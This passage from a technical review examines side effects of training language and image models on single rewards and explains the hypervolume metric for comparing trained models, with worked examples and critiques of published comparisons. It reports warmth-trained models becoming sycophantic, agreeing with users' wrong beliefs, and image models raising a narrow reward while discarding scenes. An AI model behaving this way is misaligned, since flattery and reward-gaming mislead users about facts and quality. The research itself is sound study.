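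Refusal rates fell in all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the problems in one set before training and 8% afterwards. Most of the other refusal rates ended close to zero. The models' average refusal rates were at most about 20% before training, so they had little room to fall.

Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, more than reversed the loss in three of the four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the same set. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, although it had trained only on maths. The change lowered accuracy on some of the ordinary maths tests. Accuracy was 85% instead of 90% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, but stayed at 72% on MATH-500. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, still refused almost none of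 the unanswerable maths problems and needed a mix with 30% unanswerable problems to learn to refuse them.

Training for maths can also make models worse at following instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built a test of 420 maths problems with added instructions that a program can check, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas. They trained four base models in two ways: with GRPO on a reward for correct answers, and with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model followed every instruction, and its average accuracy on maths benchmarks.

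| Base model | Instructions: before | After fine-tuning on examples | After GRPO | Maths: before | After fine-tuning on examples | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 13.6 | 23.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 14.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 20.7 | 29.1 | 32.6 |

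Every row shows a loss, but most of the losses are small. On 420 problems, the fall from 10.0% to 9.5% amounts to two problems. Only the two drops for Qwen2.5-7B, from 67 problems to 33 after fine-tuning on examples and to 44 after GRPO, are clearly larger than the expected sampling error. All four models were also poor at this test to begin with. A small extra reward for marking its reasoning separately from its answer brought Qwen2.5-7B back to 14.5% on instructions, but its maths accuracy was 24.8% instead of 28.4%.

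Fu and colleagues also varied the maximum answer length during reinforcement learning. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that followed all instructions on 17.1% of problems and scored 36.1% on maths. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, instruction following rose to 19.1% and maths fell to 28.7%. With 4,000 tokens the scores were 16.9% and 40.0%, and with 8,000 they were 14.3% and 39.8%. Doubling the limit from 4,000 to 8,000 therefore reduced instruction following further without improving maths.

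### Language models fine-tuned on examples

Two other well-known losses come from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. They are still evidence about what happens when developers train for one quality and measure others.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. On questions with known answers, the warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points for medical questions, 8.4 for questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The original error rates were between 4% and 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range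 of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Agreeing with such a belief is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Several checks support the view that warmth caused the increase in errors. Fine-tuning three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style raised error rates by at most 3 points and lowered them by as much as 13. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Prompting models to be warm, without training, produced smaller and less consistent losses.

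The damage barely showed on standard tests. The warm models matched the originals on GSM8K and on the general-knowledge test MMLU, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

Ibrahim and colleagues see a parallel in a deployed product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy. This fits their results, but a product update can change several things at once, so the withdrawal alone doesn't show which part of the training caused the problem.

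The largest loss among these language-model studies came from safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model based on Qwen-32B-Instruct, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. Each answer in the DirectRefusal dataset has a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while the answers in the SafeChain dataset contain long reasoning. The first three tests measure competition maths (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The last column is the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

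| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than Qwen-32B-Instruct had been before any reasoning training. SafeChain did far less damage to reasoning, but it also reduced harmful answers far less. The first two rows show that reasoning training had itself made the model less safe, raising the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

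The loss also varied between models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only one point on GPQA, or about two questions, after training on SafeChain, and the share of its answers that were harmful fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that it lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so they resembled the answers it already gave. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost eight points on GPQA and became no safer.

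Later work also finds this trade-off, though its size depends on the data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. The reasoning in DirectRefusal's examples was also short, but it was the same for every question, so its length may not have been the problem. *SAVeR²* (2026) tries to avoid the loss by fine-tuning the model first and then using reinforcement learning on several rewards that a program can check.

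### What separates large losses from small ones

The losses differ partly because some rewards are narrower than others. A text-rendering reward depends only on the words in the image, so a model can raise it while discarding the scene. GenEval depends on the objects, their colours and their positions, but not on whether the picture looks good. PickScore depends on the whole image and the prompt. In Wang and Pang's results, the text-rendering reward did the most damage, GenEval did less and PickScore did the least.

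The training questions can also be too narrow. Song and colleagues used a correctness reward that gave no credit for "I don't know". This did no harm on problems that all had answers, but the models did worse on unanswerable questions. Including a small share of unanswerable questions in the training data prevented this loss in most of the models.

A narrow reward can cause a large loss, but it doesn't always. The official FlowGRPO specialist learned text rendering with hardly any loss, and the two models in Flow-Map GRPO had mostly small changes when trained on the same kind of reward. The training method and settings must matter too.

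A second factor is how closely the other measures are related to the reward. HPSv2.1, ImageReward and PickScore are all human-preference scores, and Aesthetic and UnifiedReward also reward attractive pictures. When training on PickScore raises all of them, this is partly one improvement counted several times. Results are worse on measures of whether the image matches the prompt. Wang and Pang list five PickScore specialists, trained with three methods, and all five have a lower ClipScore than the guided base model. Three also have a clearly lower GenEval score, at 0.53 or 0.54 against 0.63. One of those three is the official FlowGRPO model, which runs with guidance like the base model, so a difference in guidance doesn't explain its losses.

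The contrary cases are still real improvements, and a user who wants attractive images would probably be happy with a model trained only on PickScore. But most of the tests measured something close to the reward, so these cases don't show that training on PickScore has no side effects.

The length of training explains less of the difference in losses between runs than one might expect. Wang and Pang's text-rendering specialist had the worst losses after 120 updates and 19.5 GPU-hours. Their PickScore specialist took 200 updates and 110 GPU-hours, and the official FlowGRPO model for text rendering took about 2,000 updates. An update can change a model much more in one method than in another, so these counts are not a fair measure of how much each model had changed.

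Comparing checkpoints from the same run avoids this problem. With Wang and Pang's main recipe for text rendering, the flat layouts had already appeared by update 40, when the score was 0.97, so stopping there would have saved computing time but would not have preserved the scenes. The remaining 80 updates of the full run could add only about 0.01 to the score.

The KL experiment in dFlowGRPO is more informative than any comparison of training lengths. Two runs with the same base model and reward reached the same GenEval score after the same number of steps, but the run with the KL penalty did better on most of the other measures. A model's losses elsewhere therefore depend on more than how much it gains on its reward and how long it trains.

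## Computing the hypervolume of a set of models

A table of scores often shows no clear winner, but a team that has to rank fifty checkpoints, or decide which of two training methods produced the better set of models, usually wants a single number.

An average of several scores depends on the units of each score and can hide a loss on one behind a large gain on another. Averages also work badly for sets of models. Adding a model with a new trade-off gives users another option but can lower the average, whereas adding a model never lowers the hypervolume.

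### What hypervolume measures

To compute hypervolume, treat each model's scores as the coordinates of a point, with higher scores better on every axis, and choose a reference point, usually one with poor scores. With two objectives, each model covers the rectangle that has the reference point at its lower left corner and the model's own point at its upper right. The hypervolume of a set of models is the total area that their rectangles cover, counting any overlap once. With three objectives the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume, and the definition extends to any number of objectives. For a set $S$ and a reference point $r$,

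$$\mathrm{HV}(S;r)=\Lambda\Big(\bigcup_{p\in S,\;p\ge r}[r,p]\Big)$$

where $[r,p]$ is the rectangle or box between $r$ and $p$, and $\Lambda$ is its area or volume. For a single model with $K$ objectives, this is just width times height and so on:

$$\mathrm{HV}(\{p\};r)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\;p_k-r_k)$$

This is the model's own hypervolume, which doesn't depend on any other model once the reference point is fixed. A model's exclusive contribution is the hypervolume that a set loses without it:

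$$E(p,S)=\mathrm{HV}(S;r)-\mathrm{HV}(S\setminus\{p\};r)$$

A model's exclusive contribution depends on which other models are in the set, and a model that another member dominates contributes nothing. *The Hypervolume Indicator*, a survey by Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), notes that some researchers call the hypervolume of a model on its own "inclusive", and that "hypervolume contribution" normally means the exclusive contribution.

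Eckart Zitzler and Lothar Thiele introduced hypervolume in the late 1990s as the "size of the space covered". They used it to compare evolutionary algorithms, which look for many trade-offs at once by repeatedly varying and selecting candidate solutions. It became popular largely because it is consistent with dominance. One set of models is better than another in the dominance sense if, for every model in the other set, it contains one at least as good on every objective, and the reverse is not true. The better set's hypervolume is never lower, and it is strictly higher if the set has a model above the reference point that no model in the other set matches on every objective. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, only hypervolume and measures based on it have this strict property.

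A set can have a larger hypervolume than another without dominating it. When neither set dominates the other, which one has the larger hypervolume can depend entirely on the reference point.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains two specialists and a joint model from the same base model, then scores all four models from 0 to 1 on two objectives.

| Model | First objective | Second objective |
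|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Specialist B | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Joint model J | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each specialist gained 0.40 on its own objective and lost 0.05 on the other, while J gained 0.10 on both. With the base model as the reference point, the own hypervolumes are:

- A: max(0, 0.40) × max(0, −0.05) = 0
- B: max(0, −0.05) × max(0, 0.40) = 0
- J: 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

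Now move the reference point to (0, 0) and take A, B and J as the set. The easiest way to find the area is to cut it into horizontal slices, each as wide as the best first-objective score among the models that reach that height:

- from 0 to 0.45 on the second objective, A is widest: 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.405
- from 0.45 to 0.60, J is widest: 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09
- from 0.60 to 0.90, only B remains: 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135

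The total is 0.63. Without A, J would be the widest model from 0 to 0.60, and the area would be 0.36 + 0.135 = 0.495. A's exclusive contribution is 0.63 − 0.495 = 0.135, and B's is the same by symmetry. Without J, the area would be 0.405 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.6075, so J contributes 0.0225. By this measure, each specialist contributes six times as much to the set as the joint model.

With the reference point at (0.4, 0.4), every width and height is measured from 0.4. The slices are 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025, 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 and 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, which add up to 0.07. Without A, the area is 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.015 = 0.055, so A contributes 0.015, and so does B. Without J, the area is 0.025 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0475, so J still contributes 0.0225. J, the joint model, now contributes the most, although no model's scores have changed.

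The area that only J covers is a square from 0.45 to 0.60 on both axes. A and B set its lower edges, so raising the reference point doesn't change the square until the point passes 0.45. The area that only A covers is a strip 0.30 wide that runs from the reference point to 0.45, so it shrinks as the reference point rises.

| Reference point | Own: A or B | Own: J | Exclusive: A or B | Exclusive: J |
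|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.405 | 0.36 | 0.135 | 0.0225 |
| (0.35, 0.35) | 0.055 | 0.0625 | 0.03 | 0.0225 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.0225 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The ranking by own hypervolume reverses at 0.30 and the ranking by exclusive contribution at 0.375. Between those values the two measures rank different models first, so a paper should state which measure it reports.

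### Choosing the reference point

Miranda and Von Zuben (2016), in *Single-Solution Hypervolume Maximization and its use for Improving Generalization of Neural Networks*, show what the reference point does to the score of a single model. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

$$\log\mathrm{HV}(\{p\};r)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log(p_k-r_k)$$

and a small gain on objective $k$ raises this sum in proportion to $1/(p_k-r_k)$. With the reference point at (0, 0), an extra 0.01 on A's weak second objective raises its own hypervolume by 2.2%, and an extra 0.01 on its strong first objective raises it by 1.1%. With the reference point at (0.4, 0.4), the figures are 20% and 2%. If the reference point is very far away, equal gains count almost equally and hypervolume behaves like an average. As it approaches the model's weakest score, that objective comes to outweigh all the others.

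Papers from 2026 choose the reference point in several ways. *APEX* (2026), which presents a method for training image generators on several rewards at once, uses the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, as the reference point in its main table. The four objectives were text rendering, PickScore, DeQA and Aesthetic. The APEX model's hypervolume was 10.9 times that of a model trained with fixed, equal weights.

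That ratio depends heavily on the reference point. The two models' scores were fairly close, with the APEX model scoring 0.83 against the other's 0.88 on text rendering, 23.03 against 22.62 on PickScore, 4.42 against 4.24 on DeQA and 5.92 against 5.51 on Aesthetic. Measured from zero on every axis, the APEX model's hypervolume is only 1.08 times the other's. The reference point also changes which of the paper's two specialists ranks higher. With the base model as reference, the PickScore specialist is ahead and the text-rendering specialist has a hypervolume of zero. Measured from zero, the text-rendering specialist is about 10% ahead.

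A base-model reference point has a clear meaning, since the hypervolume is then the product of the gains from training. For its plots of progress during training, *APEX* uses a lower reference point based on scores early in the run. Its advantage in those plots is 3.2 times, but they also cover ten checkpoints per method instead of one final model.

Another common rule bases the reference point on the worst observed scores. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a language model to follow stated preferences between objectives such as harmlessness and helpfulness. For each objective, they take the lowest score of any method at any preference and subtract a tenth of the range of scores. This margin keeps the worst-scoring points off the edge, where they would have no area. Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass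 Backpropagation*, use the worst scores without a margin. In the example, that would put the reference point at (0.45, 0.45) and give both specialists zero area.

The weakness of using the worst observed scores is that the reference point then depends on which models are compared. In the example, the lowest score on each objective is 0.45 and the range is 0.45, so subtracting a tenth of the range puts the reference point at 0.405 on each objective. J then contributes 0.0225 and each specialist 0.0135. Adding a failed model that scores 0.10 on both objectives reverses this ranking, because the reference point drops to 0.02 and each specialist's contribution rises to 0.129, while J's stays at 0.0225.

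Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this problem in *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*, which compares search algorithms on tasks such as planning routes. They take the best trade-offs that purely random sampling finds, note the worst value on each objective, and set the reference point a tenth of the range beyond those values. The reference point therefore doesn't change when they add another algorithm. They start from random sampling because weak algorithms can otherwise get a hypervolume of zero. Developers comparing models could similarly use a weak baseline to fix the reference point before they see any results.

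### What the theory supports

Most of the theory asks where a fixed number of points should lie to give the largest hypervolume, and in particular whether the best arrangement includes the two ends of the front. These ends correspond to the most extreme specialists. With two objectives, the answer is fully worked out only for straight fronts. If the scores on a front add up to 1, the best arrangement of $n$ points is evenly spaced, and it includes both ends when the reference point $(r,r)$ satisfies

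$$r\le-\frac{1}{n-1}$$

as *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (2021) explains. The reference point therefore has to lie a full range below the worst score on the front for two points, half a range for three and a tenth for eleven. This makes a tenth of the range a sensible margin for Lee, Cho and Park, who test each method at eleven preferences when there are two objectives. It is too small for a comparison of three models.

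When $r$ is exactly $-1/(n-1)$, all the points also contribute equally. With four points, each contributes 1/9. *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation for Fair Performance Comparison* (Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues, 2018) bases its recommendation on this idea of similar contributions from well-spread points.

For A, B and J, the rule for three points puts the reference point half a range below 0.45, at 0.225. A and B then contribute 0.0675 each, and J contributes 0.0225. This time J's contribution is low because J lies below the straight line between the specialists. If J were at the middle of that line, it would score 0.675 on both objectives, and each of the three models would contribute about 0.051.

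Real fronts are seldom straight. In *Theory of the Hypervolume Indicator*, Auger, Bader and colleagues (2009) found that the slope of a front determines where the best points lie. *Hypervolume-based multiobjective optimization* (2012) considers when the best arrangement includes the ends of the front. For some fronts, no finite reference point ensures that the ends are included. For the others, a reference point slightly worse than the worst scores on the front is enough once the number of points becomes very large. Guerreiro and colleagues add that these results don't extend easily to three objectives.

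This theory describes which points would maximize a formula, but a user may have good reasons to want something else, so it doesn't identify the right reference point for choosing between trained models. The practical solution is to fix the reference point in advance, repeat the calculation with a few others, and tell readers if the ranking changes. Ishibuchi (2022) finds that comparison results depend on the reference point and recommends using several measures.

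The results of Lee, Cho and Park show why a second measure helps. Alongside hypervolume, they report the average score after weighting each objective by the stated preference. On a summarization task, Panacea had the lowest hypervolume of five methods, at 0.79, but the highest weighted average, at 0.67. Their own method had the highest hypervolume, at 1.478, but its lead over the runner-up, at 1.470, is too small to count as a win, since the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.111 for their method and 0.026 for the runner-up.

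### Scaling each axis

Changing the units of an objective doesn't affect the rankings of models or the ratios between their hypervolumes, as long as the reference point is converted too. For example, doubling every score on one axis doubles every hypervolume. *APEX* divides PickScore by 26, DeQA by 5 and Aesthetic by 10 before multiplying the gains. This reduces the APEX model's hypervolume from 0.058 to 0.0000449 but leaves the ratio at 10.9.

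A margin defined as a share of the range adjusts to the units. A fixed margin of 0.1 would be large for text rendering, which runs from 0 to 1, but small for PickScore, which is usually above 20.

Stretching one part of an axis more than another can change how sets of models rank by hypervolume. For example, answer length can validly be measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale, but cutting an answer from 4,000 tokens to 2,000 counts four times as much as cutting it from 1,000 to 500 on the linear scale, and the same amount on the logarithmic one.

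Celik and colleagues also divide the hypervolume by its largest possible value, which is the volume between the reference point and an ideal point with the best value on every objective. The resulting scores are easier to read because they run from 0 to 1, but dividing does not change the ranking of methods measured against the same two points.

### Clipping negative gains

The formula for a single model replaces any negative difference with zero. Without this clipping, the product of two losses would count as a gain. With the base model at (0.50, 0.50) as reference, a model at (0.40, 0.40) would score −0.10 × −0.10 = 0.01, the same as J. With clipping, it correctly scores zero because it covers no area above the reference point. But a model also scores zero if it falls slightly short on one objective and is far ahead on the rest, as A and B do.

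### Which points represent a model

A trained model can count as one point or several in the calculation. The main table in *APEX* uses one final checkpoint per method, so each figure is the hypervolume of that model alone, although the caption describes it as an approximate contribution to the Pareto front. The two can be very different. The equally weighted model has a hypervolume of 0.41 in the table's units, but it adds only about 0.07 to the hypervolume of the set of trained models, because the APEX model covers most of the same space.

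Lee, Cho and Park represent each method by a set of points. Each point gives the average scores of a model's answers to prompts that state a particular preference, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Varying the preference produces eleven points per model for two objectives and thirteen for three. This suits a model meant to offer a choice of trade-offs, but comparing its eleven points with the single point of a model that can't be adjusted would be unfair. Extra points can raise hypervolume but never lower it, so each method should get the same number of points.

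Extra points also tend to make a method's hypervolume overstate its quality when the scores are noisy. A checkpoint whose score is too high by chance can push the boundary outwards, while one whose score is too low falls behind the others. Choosing the checkpoints on one set of prompts and scoring them on another reduces this bias.

Including the base model in the set can change the exclusive contributions. Adding it to A, B and J leaves the total hypervolume unchanged, because J dominates it. But the base model covers part of the square that only J had covered before, so with the reference point at (0, 0), J's exclusive contribution falls from 0.0225 to 0.02.

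### The number of objectives

Because hypervolume multiplies gains, the ratio between two models' hypervolumes grows quickly with the number of objectives. A model that gains 1.5 times as much as another on each of four objectives has about five times the hypervolume. Taking the fourth root of each hypervolume undoes this and gives the geometric mean of that model's gains. The ratio between the APEX model and the equally weighted model then falls from 10.9 to 1.8, which is a better guide to the typical difference. Much of that difference still comes from one objective, Aesthetic, on which the APEX model gained 0.53 and the equally weighted model gained 0.12.

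Near-duplicate objectives, such as two human-preference scores, also inflate these ratios. Each added objective gives a model another chance to fall below the reference point and contribute zero hypervolume.

Computing time is rarely a problem when comparing trained models. A single model needs only one subtraction and one multiplication per objective. For a set, a standard approach is the slicing used above, which sorts the points by one objective, cuts the volume into slices and solves a smaller problem in each. Guerreiro and colleagues list exact algorithms whose running time grows roughly as $n\log n$ for $n$ points with three objectives and as $n^2$ with four. For larger numbers of objectives $d$, the best known bound grows roughly as $n^{d/3}$. When the number of objectives is unlimited, the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to problems such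 as logic puzzles, so nobody expects a fast exact method for every case. With a few dozen models and four objectives, an ordinary computer finishes almost at once.

Subtracting two large, nearly equal hypervolumes to get a small exclusive contribution loses precision to rounding, which can matter more than speed. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore advise computing the contribution directly where possible. For J, that means multiplying 0.15 by 0.15 instead of subtracting 0.6075 from 0.63.

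## Why hypervolume can give a specialist zero

In the worked example, specialists A and B each gained 0.40 on their own objective, but each had an own hypervolume of zero with the base model as the reference point. Published comparisons contain similar zeros, which some papers present as evidence against training for a single reward. A zero can arise in only two ways, which support different conclusions.

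### The two causes

Let $p$ be one model in a finite set $S$, with reference point $r$. Its exclusive contribution is zero if and only if at least one of these is true:

1. On some objective, $p$ scores at or below the reference point.
2. Another model in $S$ scores at least as high as $p$ on every objective, and therefore equals or dominates it.

Either condition produces a zero. If $p$ is at or below the reference point on some objective, its box has no volume. If another model equals or dominates $p$, $p$'s box lies entirely inside that model's box, so removing $p$ leaves the total volume unchanged. *Novel algorithm to calculate hypervolume indicator of Pareto approximation set* (2007) uses the same fact to leave dominated points out of the calculation.

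To prove that nothing else can produce a zero, suppose that $p$ is above the reference point on every objective and that no other model equals or dominates it. Every other model then falls short of $p$ on at least one objective. For each objective $k$, list the other models' scores together with $r_k$, and let $m_k$ be the highest number on that list that is below $p_k$. Now take the box that runs from $m_k$ to $p_k$ on every objective. Model $p$ covers all of it. No other model covers any of its interior, because on the objective where that model falls short of $p$, it reaches $m_k$ at most. Therefore

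$$E(p,S)\;\ge\;\prod_{k}(p_k-m_k)\;>\;0$$

For own hypervolume, only the reference point can cause a zero, because no other model enters the calculation.

If a specialist is strictly best on its own reward, no other model can equal or dominate it. As long as it is also above the reference point everywhere, its contribution must be positive. Call its own reward objective 1, and let $s_1$ be the runner-up's score on it, or $r_1$ if that is higher. Then

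$$E(p,S)\;\ge\;(p_1-s_1)\prod_{k\ge 2}(p_k-r_k)$$

This is the specialist's lead on its own reward multiplied by its margins above the reference point on every other reward. For A, with the reference point at (0, 0), the product is 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135, which is A's whole contribution. A zero therefore means that the specialist did not exceed the reference point on at least one reward, or that another model matched or beat it on its own reward.

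The reverse isn't true, since a specialist can lose on its own reward and still contribute to the hypervolume. Jang and colleagues' efficiency specialist was more concise than their conciseness specialist but less accurate, so it didn't dominate the conciseness specialist. If efficiency and conciseness had been the only objectives, it would have dominated, and the conciseness specialist would have scored zero.

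Ties also produce zeros. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend counting a repeated point's contribution as zero. If A had an exact duplicate, each copy would contribute nothing, although removing both would reduce the set's hypervolume by 0.135. Two runs of the same training seldom produce identical points, but their contributions can be close to zero for the same reason.

### Zeros caused by the reference point

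All four specialists from Jang and colleagues improved on their own objectives, but each fell below the base model on at least one of the five.

| Specialist | Gain on its own objective | Below the base model on | Largest fall | Hypervolume measured from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning correctness | 0.057 | efficiency | 0.013 | 0 |
| Verification | 0.140 | efficiency, conciseness | 0.082 | 0 |
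| Efficiency | 0.140 | accuracy, reasoning correctness, verification | 0.149 | 0 |
| Conciseness | 0.028 | verification | 0.067 | 0 |

The reasoning-correctness specialist and the efficiency specialist both get zero, although the first loses about one point and the second loses fifteen. If the reference point were below every score in the data, all four would contribute positive hypervolume, because none of these models, including the base model, dominates another.

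The text-rendering specialist in *APEX* has zero hypervolume, measured from the base model, because of even smaller losses. Its DeQA score fell from 4.07 to 4.06 and its Aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.32. Its text-rendering score rose from 0.59 to 0.92, the best in the comparison, and its PickScore rose from 21.72 to 22.44. *APEX* presents this result as confirmation that training on one reward sacrifices image quality. Losses this small, from a single training run, are weak evidence for that, and the paper's other specialist, trained on PickScore, improved on all four scores.

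The lower reference point that *APEX* uses for its training plots is below this specialist on all four measures. Measured from that point, the specialist's own hypervolume is about 0.00019, compared with 0.00004 for the base model and 0.00089 for the APEX model. The specialist's exclusive contribution also becomes positive, but it remains small because the model trained with equal weights covers all but about 7% of the specialist's box. That model is only 0.04 behind on text rendering and is ahead on the other three measures.

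Zeros of this kind also occur when researchers compare search algorithms. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) reports that a reference point based on the best trade-offs found by all the algorithms can leave only the strongest algorithm with a score above zero. The full rule in Celik and colleagues' appendix prevents this by adding 0.05 to the worst loss or error that any method produced, so every solution counts.

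### A zero caused by another model

The main published example of the other cause comes from *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026), which searched for a better harness without training any model weights. A harness is the code around a language model that writes its prompts, controls when the model runs and extracts its answers. Hypervolume works the same way for harnesses because it uses only the scores, but a loss may have different causes than in a trained model.

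A coding agent, Claude Code, wrote new versions of the harness, about 100 for most kinds of task, and the search kept a version if it improved the reward. In the main system, MoMHa, the reward combined accuracy, safety and a penalty for token use. Safety meant refusing requests that were dangerous for the particular user, such as a request for alcohol from someone with hepatitis, while still helping with harmless ones. The baseline, MH, used only accuracy as its reward and follows *Meta-Harness*, an earlier system that also searches over harness code.

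The team ran 15 variants with 12 language models on 17 kinds of task. The table shows eight of them. APE, TextGrad and DSPy are prompt optimizers, which improve the prompts without changing the rest of the code.

| Variant | What it optimized | Own hypervolume | Exclusive contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoMHa | accuracy, safety and tokens | 0.481 | 0.0098 |
| MoMHa-scalar | the same, but the agent saw only the total reward | 0.447 | 0.0009 |
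| 2-phase | accuracy and safety first, then tokens | 0.425 | 0 |
| APE | accuracy | 0.406 | 0.0014 |
| MoMHa-ns | accuracy, safety and tokens, without special safety instructions | 0.400 | 0 |
| TextGrad | accuracy | 0.399 | 0 |
| MH | accuracy | 0.362 | 0 |
| DSPy | accuracy | 0.181 | 0.0104 |

DSPy has the lowest own hypervolume of all 15 variants but the largest exclusive contribution. It averaged 2,229 tokens per example on seven sets of synthetic tasks, compared with 672 for MoMHa, so it had almost no token efficiency and its box was thin. But it was also the most accurate variant on those tasks, at 0.542, so part of its box lay outside the boxes of all the others.

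MH optimized only accuracy, yet its mean accuracy on the same tasks was 0.478, lower than MoMHa's 0.539.

That average does not show that MH won on some kinds of task. MH scored 68.6% on finding the names of people, places and other entities in text, while MoMHa scored 56.2%. MH also led on multiple-choice questions, by 69.8% to 57.8%. If each kind of task counted as a separate objective, MoMHa would not dominate MH. Mukherjee and Tanjim attribute the entity-recognition loss to the token penalty, which favoured a single call that used few tokens over a separate pass for each type of entity. A variant without the penalty scored 69.1%. However, when they audited the generated code, they found that none of MH's candidates for this task could be parsed as Python. Its 68.6% may therefore come from a default harness rather than the accuracy-only search.

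### How the points were aggregated

The two hypervolume columns do not appear to use the same points. For own hypervolume, each variant has 12 points, one per language model, and each point averages that model's results over all the tasks. This favours a harness that works very well with one language model. A harness that scored 0.6 on all three objectives with every model would have a hypervolume of 0.216, measured from zero. A second harness that scored 0.8 on all three with one model and 0.2 with the other eleven would have a hypervolume of 0.512. Someone who can choose any of the 12 models might prefer the second harness, but most people who are committed to one model would not.

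Mukherjee and Tanjim say only that the exclusive contributions are at the aggregate level. Judging by the figures, they seem to have used one average point per variant. MoMHa-scalar was less safe than MoMHa and used more tokens, so it could contribute only by being more accurate. It was more accurate by about 0.2 percentage points, averaged over the 14 kinds of task that don't test safety. Multiplying that lead by MoMHa-scalar's safety and token efficiency gives roughly 0.001, close to the reported 0.0009. The contribution therefore depends on a difference in accuracy small enough to be noise.

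If each variant has one point, APE must have dominated MH. Any dominated model is dominated by at least one model that nothing else dominates, and here that has to be one of the four variants with positive contributions. Three of them, DSPy, MoMHa and MoMHa-scalar, used more tokens than MH, so they cannot have dominated it. The fourth, APE, scored 0.637 on safety to MH's 0.569 and used slightly fewer tokens in the final evaluation. The paper's combined scores imply that APE and MH were almost level on accuracy, so MH may have missed a positive contribution very narrowly.

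The choice of average matters for other variants too. Mukherjee and Tanjim also publish accuracy for each kind of task. Averaging those figures over the seven synthetic sets gives 50.7% for MH and 54.6% for MoMHa, a smaller gap than between their stated means of 0.478 and 0.539. The 2-phase variant averages 55.3% on the same sets, so MoMHa would not dominate it on this measure, although the paper reports the variant's contribution as zero.

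### Does MH's zero show that several objectives are needed?

DSPy and APE reached the three-objective front, although Mukherjee and Tanjim describe both as ignoring safety and tokens almost entirely. This contradicts their claim that only a search with several objectives can reach that front. They call the contrast between MH's zero and MoMHa's positive contribution their cleanest evidence for the claim. But three of the five variants that optimized several objectives also scored zero: the 2-phase variant, the one without safety instructions and the one without a token penalty.

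MH and MoMHa also differ in more than the number of objectives. On 10 of the 17 kinds of task, including all three safety tests, MH ran a standard hand-written harness with no search. One of these was the coding test MBPP, where MH scored 11.6% and MoMHa scored 85.0%. Where MH did search, its candidates used 2.7 million tokens, compared with 9.2 million for MoMHa. A fairer test would give an accuracy-only search the same tasks, instructions and budget.

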